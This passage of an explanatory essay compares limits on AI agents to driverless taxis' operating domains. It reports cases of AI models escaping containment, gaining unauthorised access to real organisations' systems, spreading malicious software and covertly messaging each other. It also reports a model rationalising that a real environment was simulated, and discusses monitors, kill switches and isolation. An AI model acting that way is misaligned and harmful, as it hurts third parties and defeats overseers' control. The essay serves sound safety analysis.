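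A coding agent's developer can also set exact limits, such as which folders the agent may change and which network addresses it may contact. Like a driverless taxi's geofence, these limits control where the agent acts but not whether its actions are sensible. The same command may delete a folder of old test results or the only copy of a customer's records, depending on the folder name. An agent allowed to change a company's code can also introduce a mistake without exceeding its permissions.

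### When the surroundings differ from the description

Even an exact limit fails if the developer is wrong about the agent's surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the test.

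These incidents can be compared to a domain exit, when actual conditions stop meeting a domain's definition, except that the models started outside their domain. They were meant to run in a simulated network with no outside connection, but the actual conditions never matched that. It was as if engineers had told a car's software that it was on a closed test track and then released the car on a public street. Anthropic does not itself describe the incidents in terms of operational design domains.

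The models had evidence of the mistake, and responded to it differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered its mistake. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.
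- Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence against this. It uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. In reruns, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic calls one of the problems *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the task history were much more likely to conclude that they came from a real system. This bias makes a model a poor monitor of its own domain. These models' interpretation of their surroundings seemed to depend on the task, whereas a taxi's rain sensor gives the same reading however urgent the trip is.

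Newer models did better in a simulated version of such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but it considers isolation only one of several necessary protections. A separate test supports the need for other protections. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Internet access was intended this time, so the failure resembled a taxi hitting a pedestrian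 on a street where it was permitted to drive.

Models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have got past the boundaries set for them. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, they bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* that on 20 September a model in training found a gap in another boundary and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

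Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to bar its frontier models, the most capable ones, from the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists this isolation among several protections, along with training models to behave as intended, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI limits the files, tools and networks that each model can use, separates each model's work from the underlying computer, and cuts off the whole training cluster from the internet. It also has its strongest models try to break out, to find gaps before another model does.

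OpenAI accepts that a more capable model might still get through, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese report on the same document. Cars do not present this problem, because better driving does not weaken a geofence and snowfall does not adapt to a weather limit. A more capable agent may find gaps that an earlier one missed, so a boundary's success with one model is weaker evidence that it will hold for the next.

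### A limited set of actions

An automated taxi can do only a few things, and most of the difficulty comes from the variety of situations on the street. The refund agent also has few actions, and its surroundings are simpler. If its refund tool accepts whole-dollar amounts up to $500, a tester could try all 500 possible refunds for a given booking.

The coding agent has almost unlimited actions as well as varied surroundings. With the 95 letters, digits, symbols and spaces on a standard English keyboard, the number of possible 20-character commands is

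95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 3.6 × 10<sup>39</sup>.

Most of the commands an AI agent could issue are meaningless, but nobody could list all the dangerous ones. A list of forbidden commands would have gaps, like a list of road hazards, and the agent could also get around it by writing a new program and running it with a single permitted command.

Even the refund agent has one action that is hard to limit, which is writing to the customer. It might promise a refund it cannot issue, or give wrong advice about a visa. Checks on its three tools would not prevent either mistake.

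### A safe way to stop

When the refund agent is unsure, it can pass the conversation to a member of staff. The customer has to wait, but this is usually safer than the minimal risk condition of a driverless taxi that stops in its lane, where the vehicles behind it may have to brake.

Stopping the coding agent can leave work half finished. If it is moving customer records between two databases, both may be incomplete when it stops. Programs it started may keep running. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. Stopping Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious software from the computers that had installed it.

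OpenAI has built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. It acts in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from a stored copy of each model's permission to run, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

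Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person but not always for software. If an agent acts every five seconds, it takes seven more actions in the 35 seconds before it stops. OpenAI has described using 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. At the same rate, a group of that size would take 70,000 actions.

The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program decides to stop the model. In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. An agent acting every five seconds would take 1,800 actions in that time. A company therefore has to test the whole sequence from alert to halt, not just the speed of the last step.

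### A unit of exposure

For the refund agent, a refund request is a useful unit. By the reasoning behind the mileage formula, 10,000 requests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than about

3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

of the time, or once in 3,300 requests. A large airline could gather that evidence much faster than a taxi company can drive 275 million miles. But the formula assumes that later requests resemble earlier ones. A customer who discovers a phrase that produces undeserved refunds may share it, and thousands of others may then use it.

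The coding agent has no comparable unit. Its tasks may range from changing the colour of a button to rewriting a payment system. Counting hours or commands does not work either, because an hour of harmless reading would count as much as an hour of changing live data.

An incident rate can depend heavily on the unit used to calculate it, as Anthropic's searches show. Its first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. After finding a fourth incident that this search had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower.

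Neither figure is the failure rate of a Claude agent. The larger search included training and evaluation transcripts with no link to these exercises, so most of them may have offered no opportunity for this kind of failure. A more useful denominator, which nobody has, would be the number of times a model could access a real system and believed, or had reason to believe, that the system was simulated.

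### An authority that can shrink the domain

A company can restrict its own agent even more easily than Waymo removed freeways from its route planning. If an airline finds that its agent's refund tool is dangerous, it can disconnect the tool for every customer at once.

A company can control only its own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings in which a company's agents deal with other agents. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them. In a shared marketplace, several organisations follow common rules, and none can change everything alone. On the open internet there is no central authority, so a company can withdraw its own agent but cannot restrict the others. A company whose coding agent visits websites is in a similar position.

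Public authorities also set limits. Safin and Balta note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses and that EU data protection law restricts access to personal data. These rules apply to broad categories of use and data, whereas California's DMV can remove one type of road from one company's permit.

OpenAI itself decided to pause training and ban internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal safety group may review decisions at each stage of a model's development, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's organisation, so neither is independent in the way a regulator is.

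An outside authority would also need evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration. It considers the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

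### The case for restriction

The main argument for restriction is that deployers control the agent's tools, permissions, data and running time. Safin and Balta distinguish an agent's *autonomy* (how much it acts without a person) from its *agency* (what it can perceive and affect). They divide agency into five levels.

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | reason and write from material that someone supplies |
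| 2 | use safe local tools with no access to outside systems |
| 3 | read outside sources without changing them |
| 4 | make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

Some argue that an agent that acts with little supervision should have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. For example, an agent could read new legislation around the clock and post summaries to an internal dashboard, but have no permission to change official records. A supervisor would only have to watch for problems. For work at level 5, a person could instead trigger each step.

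Safin and Balta illustrate these ideas with two examples from public administration but do not measure how much safer the restrictions make an agent. They warn that an agent with overly tight limits has almost no practical benefit. Even reading can cause harm, since a wrong summary of a law could lead an official to make a wrong decision.

A limit on running time can help because agents may forget their instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. It trained a model to remember them better, which made the model follow its instructions for longer. A developer who can do this needs a time limit less, and a strict one would rule out projects that take days.

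Many commercial uses are also narrow. Hong and colleagues argue for restricting agents at companies that cannot tolerate a single serious incident, such as a leaked patient database. These companies need to know that certain actions are impossible, not just unlikely, and they have a chance of proving it if the agent has only a few tools.

But a narrow job has its own long tail. A passenger may want a refund because of a death, a forged booking or a mistake by another airline, and the agent will pass such cases to staff. The restricted agent then depends on staff much as driverless taxis depend on remote assistance, and it can fail in the same way. A snowstorm that cancels 300 flights could produce thousands of unusual requests in an hour, when staff are already busy.

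A developer can also put a general model inside a narrow product. Khlaaf's argument for assessing each application separately, described earlier, depends on this being possible. The model may still be able to write malicious software, but the airline's refund agent has no tool for running it. This protection lasts only while the agent's list of tools stays the same. If the airline later connects the agent to its email system, it creates a new domain, and its earlier tests are little help in predicting what the agent will do with email.

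### The case against restriction

Buyers value AI agents in large part for the range of tasks they can do. Reid and colleagues regard general-purpose capability as the difference between language-model agents and narrower systems such as self-driving cars, and as the source of new opportunities and new risks. Safin and Balta describe an agent with wide powers and little supervision as the most valuable kind in theory and the hardest to deploy. A self-driving taxi restricted to Phoenix can still fully serve riders there, but a coding agent that cannot run code loses much of its usefulness.

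One reply is that buyers can keep the breadth if they accept more supervision. Suppose a coding agent runs 400 commands in a task, and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one. Approving them all takes 67 minutes, which may be longer than the agent saves. If only five commands have serious consequences, approving those takes 50 seconds, but something has to identify them first. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent to turn on a feature that identifies potentially dangerous operations and refers them to the user, according to 日本時事新聞. Reviewing only the flagged commands is worthwhile only if the feature rarely misses a dangerous one.

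Another objection is that users can ask for anything. They can ask the refund agent for a poem, a diagnosis or a refund in the name of a dead relative, and no developer could list every possible request. The best reply is that code can check the agent's resulting action instead of the user's words. A tool with a $500 limit rejects a $5,000 refund however the customer words the request. For the refund agent, this answers most of the objection, but it doesn't prevent harm from what the agent says.

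The reply is weaker for the coding agent, because one general tool gives it access to much of the digital world. A developer can still confine that tool, for example by having the agent work on a copy of the company's code, on an isolated computer without internet access, and having a person review its changes before they take effect. The agent could then not damage the live system directly, but it also could not look up new documentation, download the software that its code depends on, or investigate a fault that appears only on the live system. Any mistake that the reviewer missed would still reach the live system with the rest of the code.

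OpenAI's practice shows how hard such isolation is to maintain. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation because, as 日本時事新聞 reports, it does not think training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm. But before releasing a model, it lets employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. It tests the model's behaviour first and monitors the model closely afterwards, but it has to end the isolation before employees can find out how useful the model is.

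Users and third parties may also work against an agent's limits deliberately, unlike the bad weather that can put a taxi outside its domain. A customer may try to trick a refund agent, and a web page may contain hidden instructions for any agent that reads it. Hong and colleagues tested one defence, checks written in ordinary code, which held even when simulated users tried to trick the medical assistant. But all three of their agents had narrow jobs, so the result does not show that the same checks would work for an agent that can use a command line.

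A monitor that relies on the agent's own account can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its monitoring systems on the earlier incidents, its new systems for blocking actions as they happen caught them reliably. But systems that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Checks should therefore draw on evidence that the agent did not write, such as a record of the computers it contacted.

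Finally, an agent's own actions can change its surroundings. A driverless taxi can do this only in limited ways, such as by blocking a street. A coding agent can install software, create an account or start another program, and may then be able to do things that nobody considered when setting its permissions. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. Each action may look acceptable on its own, so approving them one at a time may not prevent a bad outcome.

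OpenAI has tried to keep models within their limits by monitoring the whole sequence of actions for signs of a workaround. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. Developers can also give each task a fresh environment and delete it afterwards, so that changes do not accumulate. This is easy for an isolated test but not for an agent that maintains a live system, because its changes are meant to last.

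### What a company gives up

These arguments lead to different answers for different deployments, even if all of them use the same model.

| Deployment | What code can rule out | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent with three tools | refunds above the limit, changes to other people's bookings | automatic handling of unusual cases |
| Coding agent on an isolated copy | direct damage to live systems, as long as the isolation holds | current documentation, work on live faults, some speed |
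| Coding agent with internet and company access | use of particular files, accounts and payment tools | relatively little usefulness |

A company can restrict a particular deployment, but it cannot permanently restrict a general-purpose model. The evidence that restrictions work is good for agents with a few tools and precise rules, although most of it comes from benchmarks rather than years of service. Isolation can also keep a coding agent within a restricted domain, but the company has to keep testing the isolation as its models improve. When an agent has the widest access, the remaining limits cover only a small part of what it can do. Safety then depends mainly on the model's behaviour and on monitors that can stop the agent in time, and in 2026 both failed at least once.
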